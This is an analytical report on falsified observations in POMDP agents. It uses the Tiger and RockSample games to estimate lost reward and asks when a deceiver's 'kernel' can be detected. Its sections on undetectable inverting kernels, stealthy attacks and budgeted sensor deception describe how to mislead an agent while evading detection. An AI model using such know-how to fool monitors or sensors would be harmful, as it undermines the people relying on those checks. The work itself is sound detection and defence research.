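# Detecting falsified observations in a POMDP agent, and what detection saves in reward

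## How a POMDP agent forms beliefs, and how its observations can be falsified

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent acting in a world whose state it cannot see directly. At each step, the agent chooses an action, the state changes (perhaps at random), and the agent receives a noisy observation. It uses these observations to update its estimate of the state, then uses that estimate to choose its next action. Engineers have used POMDPs for robot navigation, aircraft collision avoidance and the defence of computer networks.

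Anyone who changes the observations before they reach the agent can mislead its estimate of the state and reduce its reward. The agent has no other source of information about the world to check the observations against. But it has a model of how its sensors should behave, and falsified observations may fit that model poorly. How poorly they fit, and whether detecting the mismatch recovers any reward, depends on how the agent forms beliefs from observations.

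### From observations to beliefs

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, helped bring the POMDP from operations research into artificial intelligence. Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP*, who study the falsification of observations directly, define it by seven parts:

- $S$, a finite set of states of the world;
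- $A$, a finite set of actions;
- $T(s'|s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$;
- $R$, the reward for each step;
- $\Omega$, a finite set of observations;
- $O(o|s',a)$, the probability of observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$;
- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay.

The agent knows everything on this list but not the current state. Its honest model consists of its knowledge of $T$ and $O$, plus the assumption that nobody interferes with the observations.

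In place of the state the agent carries a belief $b$, a probability distribution over $S$. After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $o$, it computes a new belief by Bayes' rule:

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} b(s)\,T(s'|s,a), \qquad b'(s') = \eta\,\bar b(s')\,O(o|s',a)$$

The sum, $\bar b(s')$, is the probability of each new state given the old belief and the action, before the agent receives the observation. The factor $O(o|s',a)$ then weights each state by how likely it makes the observation, and $\eta$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

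A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows how moves and observations both change an agent's belief. A robot is in one of four cells in a row, and the third cell is the goal. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, but the robot stays put if it would hit an end wall. The robot can tell only whether it is at the goal. It starts with belief 1/3 on each of the three ordinary cells, moves east, and does not see the goal. Its belief over the four cells becomes (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief is (0.10, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The robot is now fairly sure that it is at the east wall, even though it has never seen the goal.

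The scaling constant deserves more attention than it usually gets. Its inverse is

$$\frac{1}{\eta} = \sum_{s'} \bar b(s')\,O(o|s',a)$$

and this is the probability that the honest model gave to the observation before it arrived: the predictive probability. For the robot in the corridor it works out at 0.67 for the first failure to see the goal and 0.55 for the second. Kaelbling and colleagues treat the number as a normalising factor and move on, which is reasonable if the model is correct. An agent that doubts its sensors has a use for it. A run of low predictive probabilities means that the honest model keeps giving poor forecasts, and the agent gets these numbers free, because it cannot update its belief without them. Multiplied together, they give the probability of the whole sequence of observations under the honest model, given the actions taken.

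### The Tiger problem

Most of this can be worked out by hand in a very small game. An agent faces two closed doors with a tiger behind one of them, and begins with belief 0.5 on each. The agent can listen, which gives a reward of −1 and produces a reading of "tiger left" or "tiger right" that is correct with probability 0.85. It can also open a door, which ends the game and gives a reward of +10 for the safe door or −20 for the tiger's door. Zhang and Zhu use these rewards. The original version by Kaelbling and colleagues has a penalty of −100 for the tiger and starts afresh after each opened door, so figures from the two versions are not directly comparable.

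Suppose the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the sum over $T$ drops out. The weight on "left" is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and the weight on "right" is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. They add up to 0.5, the predictive probability of that reading, and dividing by it gives a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. If the agent listens again and hears the tiger on the left, the weights are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, the predictive probability is 0.745, and the belief rises to 0.97. If it hears the tiger on the right instead, the predictive probability is 0.255 and the belief falls back to 0.5.

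The agent uses its belief to decide when to stop listening. If it assigns probability $p$ to "left", opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of $10p - 20(1-p)$, or $30p - 20$. That is −5 at the start, 5.5 after one "left" reading and 9.1 after two. Similar calculations explain the form of the best policy that Kaelbling and colleagues found for their harsher version, which is to keep listening until one side is two readings ahead. Only the size of the lead matters, because each "left" reading multiplies the odds on the left door by 0.85/0.15, about 5.7, and each "right" reading divides them by the same amount.

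The belief also has a limit as a summary of the agent's history, the record of its actions and observations. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic, which means that under the honest model, the rest of the history adds nothing about the current state. But the history can also hold evidence about whether the observations are honest, which the belief doesn't retain. For example, if an agent listens four times and hears left, right, left, right, its belief returns to 0.5, where it started. The predictive probabilities of these readings were 0.5, 0.255, 0.5 and 0.255, so the sequence had a probability of about 0.016 under the honest model. Four tosses of a fair coin would produce it with probability 0.0625, nearly four times as high. This is mild evidence that the readings have nothing to do with the tiger, but it can't be recovered from the belief. To test its sensors,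 an agent has to keep the history, or at least a tally drawn from it.

### Deception and deceptive kernels

According to Kaelbling and colleagues, the belief gives the true probabilities of the states, provided that the agent computes it from a correct observation and transition model. Falsification breaks this condition, but the agent still computes its belief in the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) starts from the dictionary definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false". Philosophers have narrowed this definition in several ways. One requirement that fits the POMDP case closely is that the false belief must come from evidence the deceiver supplied. Feeding the agent a false reading meets this requirement, but drugging someone into a false belief does not, and by the same reasoning neither does overwriting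 the agent's stored belief.

Many philosophers also require intention, but it makes little difference to detection. A microphone with its two channels wired the wrong way round produces the same readings as an adversary who swaps them, so no test on the readings alone can tell the two apart. Zhang and Zhu's model likewise leaves out the adversary's aims and covers only what happens to the observations.

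They call the rule that falsifies the observations a deceptive kernel. It takes the original observation $o$ and returns another one, $o' = \text{Kernel}(o)$, possibly at random. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen, 2025) describes a stricter variant, in which the deceiver picks a fixed function from readings to readings before the run begins and cannot change it afterwards. In the paper's example, a robot finds its way by six coloured beacons, and the defenders of a site swap some of the colours, within a budget, to draw the robot towards a guard tower.

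Four kernels for the Tiger problem cover a useful range, differing mainly in how often the agent still receives the true observation.

| Kernel | What it does to a reading | Share of readings it changes | Rate at which the agent hears the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Nothing | 0 | 0.85 |
| Noise-adding | Flips it with probability 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.60 |
| Random | Replaces it with a fair coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
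| Inverting | Flips it every time | 1 | 0.15 |
| Always-false | Names the wrong door | 0.85 | 0 |

The noise-adding, random and always-false kernels come from Zhang and Zhu, who tested them on trained agents to measure how much reward they lost. This report adds the inverting kernel. Its rate is derived from the rules of the game, in which 15% of readings are wrong, so inverting every reading leaves only those 15% correct. The shares of changed readings are also derived.

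Zhang and Zhu's formula for the noise-adding kernel removes only correct readings, so a deceiver must know which readings are correct to use it. A deceiver without that knowledge can give the agent the same mix of readings by flipping each one with probability $f$, whether or not it is correct. The truth rate is then $0.85(1-f) + 0.15f$, which equals 0.6 when $f$ is about 0.357.

The always-false kernel has no such substitute. The most a rule that sees only the reading can do is flip every reading, which still leaves 15% of them true on average over the tiger's two positions. To make every reading false, the deceiver must flip only the correct ones, so it must know where the tiger is. This kernel therefore does not strictly fit Zhang and Zhu's own definition, which is a function from observations to observations. It is a realistic threat only from someone with access to the state, such as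 the person who placed the tiger.

As Zhang and Zhu point out, a changed reading is not the same as a false one. The natural reading may be wrong, and the kernel may happen to correct it. The inverting kernel changes more readings than the always-false kernel but still produces some true ones.

A truth rate does not completely describe a kernel. A fixed function that turns every reading into "tiger left" has the same average truth rate as the random kernel, 0.5, but it produces a history of identical readings, while the random kernel's history looks like a series of coin tosses.

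*A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) uses a distinction from military writing between hiding the real and showing the false. The random kernel hides the real, and the inverting kernel shows the false. Hiding can also mislead an agent that trusts its sensors. Because the agent still applies the honest model, a single coin-toss reading gives it a belief of 0.85 in one of the doors, and half the time it is the wrong door. If it knew the readings were random, its belief would stay at 0.5. This weakens the objection, which some philosophers would make, that hiding is not deception because it leaves the victim ignorant rather than mistaken.

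How far can one false reading push the belief? Let $p_0$ be the agent's belief in the true position of the tiger before it listens. Zhang and Zhu compare the belief in that position after a true reading with the belief after a false one, and show that the ratio of the two lies between 1 and

$$\left(\frac{0.85}{0.15}\right)^2 \approx 32.1$$

The ratio approaches 32.1, the top of that range, only as $p_0$ approaches zero, when the agent has already almost ruled out the true position. From an even prior, the agent's belief in the true position is 0.85 after a true reading and 0.15 after a false one, a ratio of 5.7. At $p_0 = 0.97$ the beliefs are 0.995 and 0.85, and the ratio is below 1.2. The number 32.1 is more informative as a statement about odds. A true reading multiplies the odds on the true position by 5.7 and a false one divides them by 5.7, so replacing a true reading with a false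 one divides the odds by 32.1, whatever the prior. After a false reading, the agent needs one true reading to return to its earlier odds and a second to reach the odds it would have had with an accurate sensor.

### False alarms, missed detections and KL divergence

Deciding whether someone is falsifying the observations is a hypothesis test, which means using a rule fixed beforehand to choose between two explanations of the data. Suppose a gambler knows that a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 80% of the time. Before tossing it ten times, she decides to call it weighted if she sees at least eight heads.

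Her rule can go wrong in two ways. A fair coin lands heads at least eight times in ten with probability 0.055, and she then raises a false alarm by accusing an honest coin. A weighted coin lands heads fewer than eight times with probability 0.32, and she then lets it pass, which is a missed detection. If she requires nine heads, the probability of a false alarm drops to 0.011, but the probability of a missed detection rises to 0.62. With a fixed number of tosses, changing the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. More tosses help. With twenty tosses and a threshold of fourteen heads, the probability of a false alarm stays at about 0.058 and the probability of a missed detection falls to 0.087. However, more tosses also increase the detection delay, which is the time between the start of the cheating and the alarm.

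A POMDP can include the same two error rates. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) describes a system with three states, one of them an attack, and gives its attack detector a false-positive and a false-negative probability. The agent then weighs an alarm as one more noisy observation.

How much data the gambler needs depends on how different the two coins are, and the standard measure of this is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. If the data really come from distribution $P$ and the rival explanation is $Q$, it is

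$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

in units called nats, because the logarithm is the natural one. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of "weighted" by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that multiplier when the coin really is weighted: 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.193 nats per toss. Evidence of 20 to 1 amounts to ln 20, about 3 nats, so the gambler can expect to need roughly 16 tosses. Against a coin that lands heads only 60% of the time the divergence is 0.020 nats, and she would need around 150. If the two distributions are identical the divergence is zero, and no number of tosses will tell them apart. The order of the two matters, too: when the coin is in fact fair, evidence against "weighted" builds up at 0.223 nats per toss.

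A deceiver can use the same measure to plan behaviour that keeps the divergence small. Rahmani and colleagues trace this approach to earlier work by Karabag and others.

The agent in front of the two doors has a harder job than the gambler, who can see which tosses came up heads. The agent cannot see which of its readings were true until it opens a door, so it cannot directly count how often they are true, which is the rate that distinguishes one kernel from another. It can only compare the pattern of its history with the patterns it would expect under the honest model.

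## Measuring the reward lost to falsified observations

An agent that treats every reading as true can lose reward to falsification by acting on a wrong belief, which in the Tiger problem means opening the tiger's door, or by spending too long gathering readings. Zhang and Zhu measured both effects in the Tiger problem and in a larger game about a rover that collects rocks. The losses were large, but the experiments' design makes it hard to tell how much of each loss came from the false readings alone. For the Tiger problem, a short calculation can determine this amount.

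### The Tiger experiments

Zhang and Zhu's Tiger agent estimates the long-run value of each of its three actions as a straight line over beliefs from 0 to 1. It takes the action whose line is highest at its current belief. Training adjusts the lines over 4,500 games. Zhang and Zhu trained the agent with honest readings and with each of three kernels, and ran 1,000 validation games in each condition. A game ended after 50 steps if the agent had not opened a door.

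| | Honest | Noise-adding | Random | Always-false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted return | 4.42 | −2.91 | −7.61 | −19.50 |
| Undiscounted return | 4.90 | −3.01 | −9.96 | −20.47 |
| Games ending at the safe door | 895 | 623 | 488 | 0 |
| Games ending at the tiger's door | 105 | 376 | 479 | 999 |
| Other games | 0 | 1 | 33 | 1 |
| Average number of listens | 1.33 | 1.42 | 5.20 | 1.28 |

The discounted return (with a discount factor of 0.95) understates the harm done by the random kernel, because an agent that listens longer receives the penalty for opening the wrong door later, when it is discounted more. The random kernel lowers the agent's return by 12.0 points with discounting and 14.9 without it. About 3.9 of the 14.9 points are lost to extra listening, and nearly all the rest to opening the wrong door.

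Zhang and Zhu describe how random readings can keep an agent listening. Suppose the agent opens a door only when its belief in one side rises above 0.85, which requires two more readings for that side than for the other. Two readings that disagree cancel out. With honest readings, the first two disagree with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, so the agent is still listening after four readings with probability 0.255², or 0.065. Coin tosses disagree half the time, which raises that probability to 0.25. After ten readings, the probability is 0.03 with coin tosses and 0.001 with honest readings. The agent responds to each disagreement by listening again, but another coin toss gives it no information about the tiger.

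This explanation accounts for the direction of the effect but not its size. Under the random kernel, an agent with this rule would listen four times on average and would still be undecided after 50 readings in only about three in a hundred million games. Zhang and Zhu put 33 of their 1,000 games under "other cases", and report that in extreme cases the agent could not choose a door within 50 steps. If it spent all 50 steps listening in each of those 33 games, they would account for nearly a third of all its listening. The rule doesn't fit the honest agent either. That agent averaged 1.33 listens, so it must usually have opened a door after one reading, and an agent that does this never falls into the trap.

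### What separate training does to the results

The mismatch probably arises because Zhang and Zhu trained the agent separately under each kernel. The table therefore compares four agents with four different sets of lines, and the one in the random column learned its lines from purely random readings. That agent's losses include the effects of false readings on both its training and its choices.

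After 4,500 training games under a kernel that made every reading false, Zhang and Zhu's agent still opened the tiger's door in 999 of 1,000 validation games. Training could have reduced this loss, because the door indicated as the tiger's was always the safe one. An agent that learned this could have listened once, opened that door and earned 9 points in every game.

Emami, Hamlet and Crane (2015) describe a Tiger agent of the same type in *POMDPy*, a Python toolkit that Zhang and Zhu cite, and a weakness that may explain this. Training adjusts the agent's value for one belief to agree with its own value for the next, so the agent can settle on values that are consistent but biased. Their trained agent opened the wrong door about 146 times in 1,000 games, compared with about 149 for a planner that looked one step ahead and about 102 for one that looked eight steps ahead. The trained agent's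 returns were not better than the one-step planner's by a statistically significant margin.

With 999 wrong doors and an average of 1.28 listens, the undiscounted return under always-false readings should be about −21.3, but Zhang and Zhu report −20.47. They ran a validation game after every tenth training game, so the averages may include games from before the agent had finished learning. Differences of about a point between conditions are therefore not worth interpreting, but the main losses are far larger.

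### The loss of an agent with a fixed rule

These problems disappear if the agent follows one fixed rule and never learns. Here, it listens until one side has two more readings than the other, then opens the door on the side with fewer. All the figures below follow from the rules of the game, without discounting.

The lead-of-two rule is the best under the honest model. With a lead of one, opening a door yields an average reward of 5.5, while continuing to listen yields 7.4. With a lead of two, opening a door yields 9.1, while listening once more before deciding yields 8.4.

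Let $q$ be the rate at which the agent hears the truth. Since a disagreement returns the agent to where it started, the readings can be taken in pairs. A pair agrees on the true position with probability $q^2$ and on the false one with probability $(1-q)^2$, and the agent opens a door as soon as a pair agrees. This gives

$$P(\text{safe door}) = \frac{q^2}{q^2+(1-q)^2}, \qquad \text{average listens} = \frac{2}{q^2+(1-q)^2}$$

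The average return is then $30P - 20$ for the door, minus one point for each listen.

| Kernel | Truth rate $q$ | Safe door | Average listens | Average return | Loss against honest readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.85 | 97% | 2.7 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Noise-adding | 0.60 | 69% | 3.8 | −3.1 | 9.5 |
| Random | 0.50 | 50% | 4.0 | −9.0 | 15.4 |
| Inverting | 0.15 | 3% | 2.7 | −21.8 | 28.2 |
| Always-false | 0 | 0% | 2.0 | −22.0 | 28.4 |

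The calculation supports Zhang and Zhu's ranking of their three kernels but gives somewhat larger losses than theirs. Part of the difference arises because their agent earned only 4.90 of a possible 6.4 without falsified observations, so it had less reward to lose.

Extra listening accounts for little of the lost reward. Under the random kernel, the agent loses 15.4 points in total compared with unfalsified observations. It listens 1.3 more times, which accounts for 1.3 points, and it loses the other 14.1 by opening wrong doors.

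The inverting kernel reduces the agent's reward almost as much as the always-false kernel, which requires the deceiver to know the tiger's position. That knowledge therefore lets a deceiver reduce the reward by only 0.2 points more.

The deceiver can also make the sensor worthless by flipping fewer than half of its readings. If it flips each reading with probability 0.27, the truth rate drops to 0.66 and the agent's average return is zero. At a flipping probability of 0.40, the average return is −5, which the agent could get by opening a door at random without listening. Beyond that point, the agent does worse with the sensor than without it, because listening lowers its return and it trusts the readings too much. The size of a loss doesn't determine how much of it is recoverable. For example, an agent that knew about the inverting kernel could reverse each reading.

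### Falsified readings for a rover

Zhang and Zhu's second game, RockSample, is closer to a practical task. A rover crosses a map with eight rocks on the way to an exit. It knows its own position and the rocks' positions, but not which rocks are good. At each step it can move, sample the rock at its location, or check any rock from a distance and receive a reading of "good" or "bad". The reading's accuracy depends on the distance.

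The rover plans with an algorithm called POMCP, which represents the belief as a collection of possible states. At every step, the algorithm simulates many futures from these states and chooses the action that does best in the simulations. When a real reading arrives, it keeps the states whose simulated reading matches the real one. Zhang and Zhu ran 500 games in each condition.

| | Honest | Noise-adding | Random | Always-false |
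|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted return | 23.42 | 21.34 | 15.68 | 10.04 |
| Discounted return | 15.26 | 13.78 | 8.93 | 5.68 |
| Rocks sampled per game | 1.34 | 1.15 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Checks per game | 4.37 | 4.50 | 5.74 | 5.57 |
| Steps per game | 14.21 | 13.88 | 14.65 | 12.86 |

More simulations and larger collections of states made very little difference, so a shortage of computing effort doesn't explain the losses.

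Falsified readings also changed the rover's route. The rover explored most widely when its readings were unfalsified, and it visited fewer cells as the kernels became more damaging. When the readings were always false, it took nearly the same short path to the exit every time.

Zhang and Zhu then tried to trace the rover's mistakes to particular false readings. For each falsified reading about a rock the rover later reached, they checked whether the rover had acted in line with it, by sampling a bad rock after a reading of "good" or passing over a good rock after a reading of "bad". The rover had done so for 51% of these readings under the noise-adding kernel, 76% under the random kernel and 98% under the always-false kernel. When the readings were honest, it acted in line with 98% of them.

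These percentages measure how often readings and actions agree, which is weaker than showing that the readings caused the actions. The rover may check the same rock several times, and each check counts separately. It may also cross a rock's cell on its way to the exit and ignore the rock for reasons unrelated to the reading. The percentages leave out readings of "good" after which the rover never visited the rock, and under the always-false kernel these make up 1,621 of the 2,784 readings. A better test would be to replay the same game with the true reading restored and see whether the rover chose differently.

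Oddly, in almost every mistake that Zhang and Zhu attribute to a falsified reading, the rover passed over a good rock rather than sampling a bad one. This was true of all 85 mistakes under the noise-adding kernel, 513 of 521 under the random kernel and all 1,134 under the always-false kernel.

The returns show the same thing. Zhang and Zhu do not list the rewards, but a common version of the game, in H2R's *problems.rocksample package*, gives +10 for sampling a good rock, −10 for a bad one and +10 for reaching the exit. These values fit the results closely. With honest readings, 1.34 good rocks and the exit come to 23.4. Under the random kernel, 0.57 good rocks and the exit come to 15.7, and the rover earned 15.68, so practically every rock it sampled was good. Coin tosses contain no information about the rocks, so a planner that relied on them should have sampled bad rocks about as often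 as good ones.

The rover's behavior is more puzzling when readings are always false, because bad rocks looked good to it, yet it sampled none. The planner's simulator may have included the kernel, but Zhang and Zhu do not say whether it did. Emami and colleagues say their toolkit uses a single model both to simulate steps and to update the belief, so the contents of that model matter a good deal.

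The rover's return of 10.04 under the always-false kernel is not what we would expect whether the simulator left the kernel out or included it. If the simulator left it out, the rover would treat the false readings as true, go to bad rocks expecting to gain 10 points, and lose 10 on each. Its return should then fall below the 10 points it gets just for leaving the map. If the simulator included the kernel, the rover would in effect know that "bad" means good. Because every reading is false, this would give it a perfect sensor, and it should earn more than the 23.42 it earned with unfalsified readings.

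A third possible explanation is in the game's rules. In Zhang and Zhu's version, the rover gains from a sample only if the rock is good and the rover believes it is good. It is penalized for sampling a rock that is bad or that it believes is bad. A planner needs the rock's true quality to simulate this reward. If the simulator supplied it, every simulated sample would bring a penalty wherever belief and truth disagreed. Always-false readings make them disagree on every rock the rover checks, so the rover would sample nothing and leave. With random readings, it would miss many good rocks but almost never sample a bad one. This matches the results, but it is inferred from the numbers, and Zhang and Zhu do not report it. Emami and colleagues also warn that the RockSample game in their toolkit needs some work before it fully matches the standard version.

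Another experiment adds to the doubt about the simulator. Zhang and Zhu gave the rover one extra point for every falsified reading it received. Under the random kernel, the rover's average number of checks rose from 5.47 to 36.14 per game, and its discounted return rose from 8.63 to 13.85. A planner that chooses actions by simulation can seek this bonus only if its simulated checks include it, so the simulator probably contained some form of the kernel, at least in this variant.

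The RockSample returns are therefore a poor guide to what an unsuspecting rover would lose. The early exits may come from the simulator rather than from caution that falsified readings generally produce. A rover that trusted always-false readings would probably do worse than 10.04, since it would collect penalties on the way. The Tiger results, especially the calculation above, are firmer evidence.

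The agent did not test its readings in either game, so the experiments measure the reward lost when an agent does not check for falsification. They do not show which kernels an agent could detect.

### Choosing which readings to change

Zhang and Zhu's kernels treat every reading the same way and have no target. A deceiver who wants the agent to end up in a particular place can be more selective. Rahmani and colleagues worked out how to choose the most effective changes when each one uses up part of a limited budget.

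In the model, each position on a map always produces the same reading, though several positions may share a reading. The robot's movements are partly random. It follows a finite-state controller, a fixed table that maps the current reading and a small amount of memory to the next action and the next memory. The deceiver knows this table when choosing its changes, and can alter any reading except the one at the starting position, because the robot knows where it starts.

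For any given set of changes, the deceiver can solve a system of linear equations to find the probability that the robot reaches the decoy, because the robot's position and memory together determine the probabilities of its next position and memory. Rahmani and colleagues prove, however, that choosing the best set of changes is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their proof builds on the knapsack problem, in which someone must pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. The resources needed to alter a reading correspond to an item's weight, and the added probability of reaching the decoy corresponds to its value.

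They solve moderate cases by writing the problem as a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no variable for each pair of readings records whether the deceiver turns the first into the second. Other variables hold the probability of reaching the decoy from each situation, and a general-purpose solver finds the best combination. The programme grows quickly, and a 45-by-45 grid needs more than 1.6 million variables.

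In the main example, a robot starts in one corner of a 5-by-5 grid and tries to reach the opposite corner, while the deceiver wants it to enter a hazardous cell in the middle. Seven sensors each cover part of the grid, and the remaining cells give a blank reading. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8. With unfalsified readings, it reaches its goal with probability 0.915 and the hazard with probability 0.085.

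Changing one reading raises the probability of reaching the hazard to 0.720. The original reading would normally send the robot east, but its replacement sends it north, so the robot turns too early and walks up the column that contains the hazard. A single path of this kind has a probability of 0.41. Allowing the deceiver two changes raises the probability of reaching the hazard to 0.861, and allowing more adds almost nothing (0.862 with three changes and 0.864 with four or more).

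This experiment is cleaner than Zhang and Zhu's in one respect, because the same robot with the same controller faces both the honest and the altered readings. But the robot is easy to deceive, because it has no belief to update and no model of its sensors, and its deceiver knows exactly how it will respond to every reading. The results also measure the probability of reaching a place, not a loss of reward, so they can't be compared directly with the Tiger returns.

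The method of changing readings carries over to the Tiger problem, which has only two readings. If the deceiver turns "tiger right" into "tiger left" and leaves the other reading alone, the lead-of-two agent always hears "left" twice and opens the right-hand door. It is correct half the time, and its average return is −7 (derived). If the deceiver also turns "left" into "right", this gives the inverting kernel, and the return falls to −21.8. The first change lowers the return by 13.4 points and the second by another 14.8, so, unlike on the grid, the second change does slightly more damage than the first. The single change lowers the return by two points less than the random kernel, which has the same truth rate, because the agent never hears two readings that disagree and so stops after two listens.

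## Deciding whether the falsification leaves a trace

An agent can detect falsified readings only if the falsification changes which histories the agent is likely to record. These histories exclude rewards, which are a separate source of evidence.

Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy, a rule that chooses each action from the history so far. Each history $h$ has probability $P(h)$ when the readings are unfalsified and $Q(h)$ when a kernel falsifies them. The falsification is undetectable exactly when $Q(h) = P(h)$ for every $h$. If the two are equal, any test will raise the alarm equally often with and without falsification. If they differ, some history is more likely under the kernel, and a test that raises the alarm only on that history will do so more often with falsification than without, though perhaps by a tiny margin.

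Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector does better than a random guess. They compare the rate of correct detections with the rate of false alarms, because a detector that always raises the alarm catches every attack. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, apply the same standard to an agent's history of actions and observations, and call an attack that meets it a perfect illusory attack.

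The criterion depends on the policy because the policy determines which histories can occur. An agent that opens a door without listening has no readings to test, so it cannot detect any kernel. The probability of a given history $h$ is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the predictive probabilities of its readings. The action probabilities are the same in $P(h)$ and $Q(h)$, so they cancel when the agent compares the two.

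### What any test can achieve

A test amounts to a set $A$ of histories on which the agent raises the alarm. Its false-alarm rate is $P(A)$ and its miss rate is $1 - Q(A)$, so the two add up to $1 - [Q(A) - P(A)]$. The largest value that the bracket can take, over all possible sets, is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

$$TV(Q,P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_h |Q(h) - P(h)|$$

The agent reaches this value by raising the alarm on every history that is more likely under the kernel than under the honest model. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, combine this with a standard inequality to get a bound in terms of the KL divergence:

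$$\text{false alarms} + \text{misses} \;\geq\; 1 - TV(Q,P) \;\geq\; 1 - \sqrt{1 - e^{-D(Q\|P)}}$$

For any test, the error rates add up to at least 1 when the divergence is zero, which a coin toss achieves. This lower bound falls to 0.69 at 0.1 nats and 0.20 at 1 nat.

The KL divergence is a less precise guide to detectability than the total variation distance, but it is easier to work with because it is additive. The divergence over ten independent games is ten times that of one game. Within a game, it is the sum of each reading's expected contribution, given the readings before it.

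### Why listening cannot expose the inverting kernel

The inverting kernel lowers the lead-of-two agent's score by 28.2 points per game, and an agent that starts with an even prior can never detect it by listening.

Suppose the agent listens $n$ times and hears "left" $k$ times. If the tiger is on the left, each "left" has probability 0.85 and each "right" has probability 0.15. If the tiger is on the right, these are reversed. The agent doesn't know which case it is in, so under the honest model the probability of its sequence is the average of the two:

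$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.85)^k (0.15)^{n-k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.15)^k (0.85)^{n-k}$$

The inverting kernel swaps 0.85 and 0.15. This swaps the two terms, so their sum stays the same, and every sequence of any length is exactly as probable as before.

The result also holds if the agent uses what it has heard to decide when to stop listening, because its policy responds in the same way to the same readings. Its predictive probabilities also look normal. Its belief usually converges on the wrong door, as confidently as it would converge with unfalsified readings.

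Statisticians know this problem from hidden Markov models (HMMs), in which a hidden state changes at random and produces an observation at each step. While the agent only listens, the Tiger problem is an HMM with two states. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (Zubia and Jansen, 2026) studies when observations can determine such a model. If two models give every observation sequence the same probability, no amount of data can distinguish them. The simplest way to produce such a pair is to rename the hidden states, which reorders the starting, transition and observation probabilities together.

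The inverting kernel reorders only the observation probabilities. In the Tiger problem, reordering the starting and transition probabilities as well would change nothing, because the tiger is equally likely to start behind either door and never moves. The inverted game is therefore the honest game with the names "left" and "right" exchanged.

Statisticians usually treat such a pair as the same model. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013), for example, shows that the distribution of three consecutive observations determines a model's parameters "up to label swapping of the hidden states". Someone fitting a model to data can name the states however is convenient, but the agent's "left" refers to a particular door, and all of the loss comes from confusing it with "right".

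HMM theory also provides a way to check other kernels. Zubia and Jansen use a classical theorem that if two models with $n$ and $n'$ hidden states differ at all, they differ on some sequence of at most $n + n' - 1$ observations. For the Tiger problem, this limit is three listens if the kernel treats each reading separately. A defender can then compare the probabilities of the eight possible three-reading sequences with and without falsification, and if all eight match, longer sequences will match too. A kernel that switches between two modes has four hidden states when combined with the tiger's position, which raises the limit to five listens.

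Checking one suspected kernel is easy even in larger problems, because known algorithms decide in polynomial time whether two models are equivalent (Kiefer and Sistla, 2015, *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*). But Zubia and Jansen prove that deciding whether any undetectable alternative exists is NP-hard for HMMs in general, even when the alternatives may differ only in certain entries, so probably no efficient method works in every case. The problem may be easier for a restricted family of kernels.

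In control engineering, the second part of *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) defines an attack as undetectable if the system's output matches what it would produce without an attack from a different starting state. The inverting kernel closely fits this definition because, with the tiger on the left, it produces the readings of an unfalsified sensor with the tiger on the right.

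Symmetry can hide falsified signals in real machines. *Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks on Encrypted Bilateral Teleoperation System* (2024) describes a robot arm that a person operates remotely. The arm's equations of motion contain trigonometric functions, whose symmetry allows an attacker to reflect the signals without leaving a trace in the measurements. Franzmeyer and colleagues also used symmetries of the environment to build their perfect attacks on simulated control tasks.

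### The traces of other kernels

Most kernels change the pattern of readings. The table below gives the KL divergence from the honest model, in nats, after a fixed number of listens, and the next column gives it for one game played by the lead-of-two agent. All figures follow from the rules of the game with an even prior. The last row is the fixed function that turns every reading into "tiger left".

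| Kernel | 1 listen | 2 listens | 5 listens | 10 listens | Lead-of-two game | Points lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-adding | 0 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 9.5 |
| Random | 0 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 1.74 | 0.27 | 15.4 |
| Inverting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28.2 |
| Always-false | 0 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 1.63 | 0.29 | 28.4 |
| Always "left" | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.51 | 2.32 | 0.99 | 13.4 |

The harm a kernel does doesn't reliably predict how easily the agent can detect it. The inverting and always-false kernels do nearly the same harm, but only the always-false kernel leaves a trace. The kernel that always reports "left" does less harm than the random kernel but leaves more than three times as much evidence per game. If detection requires evidence of 20 to 1, or about 3 nats, the lead-of-two agent would need roughly three games to detect the "left" kernel, ten to detect the always-false kernel,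 and thirteen to detect the noise-adding kernel.

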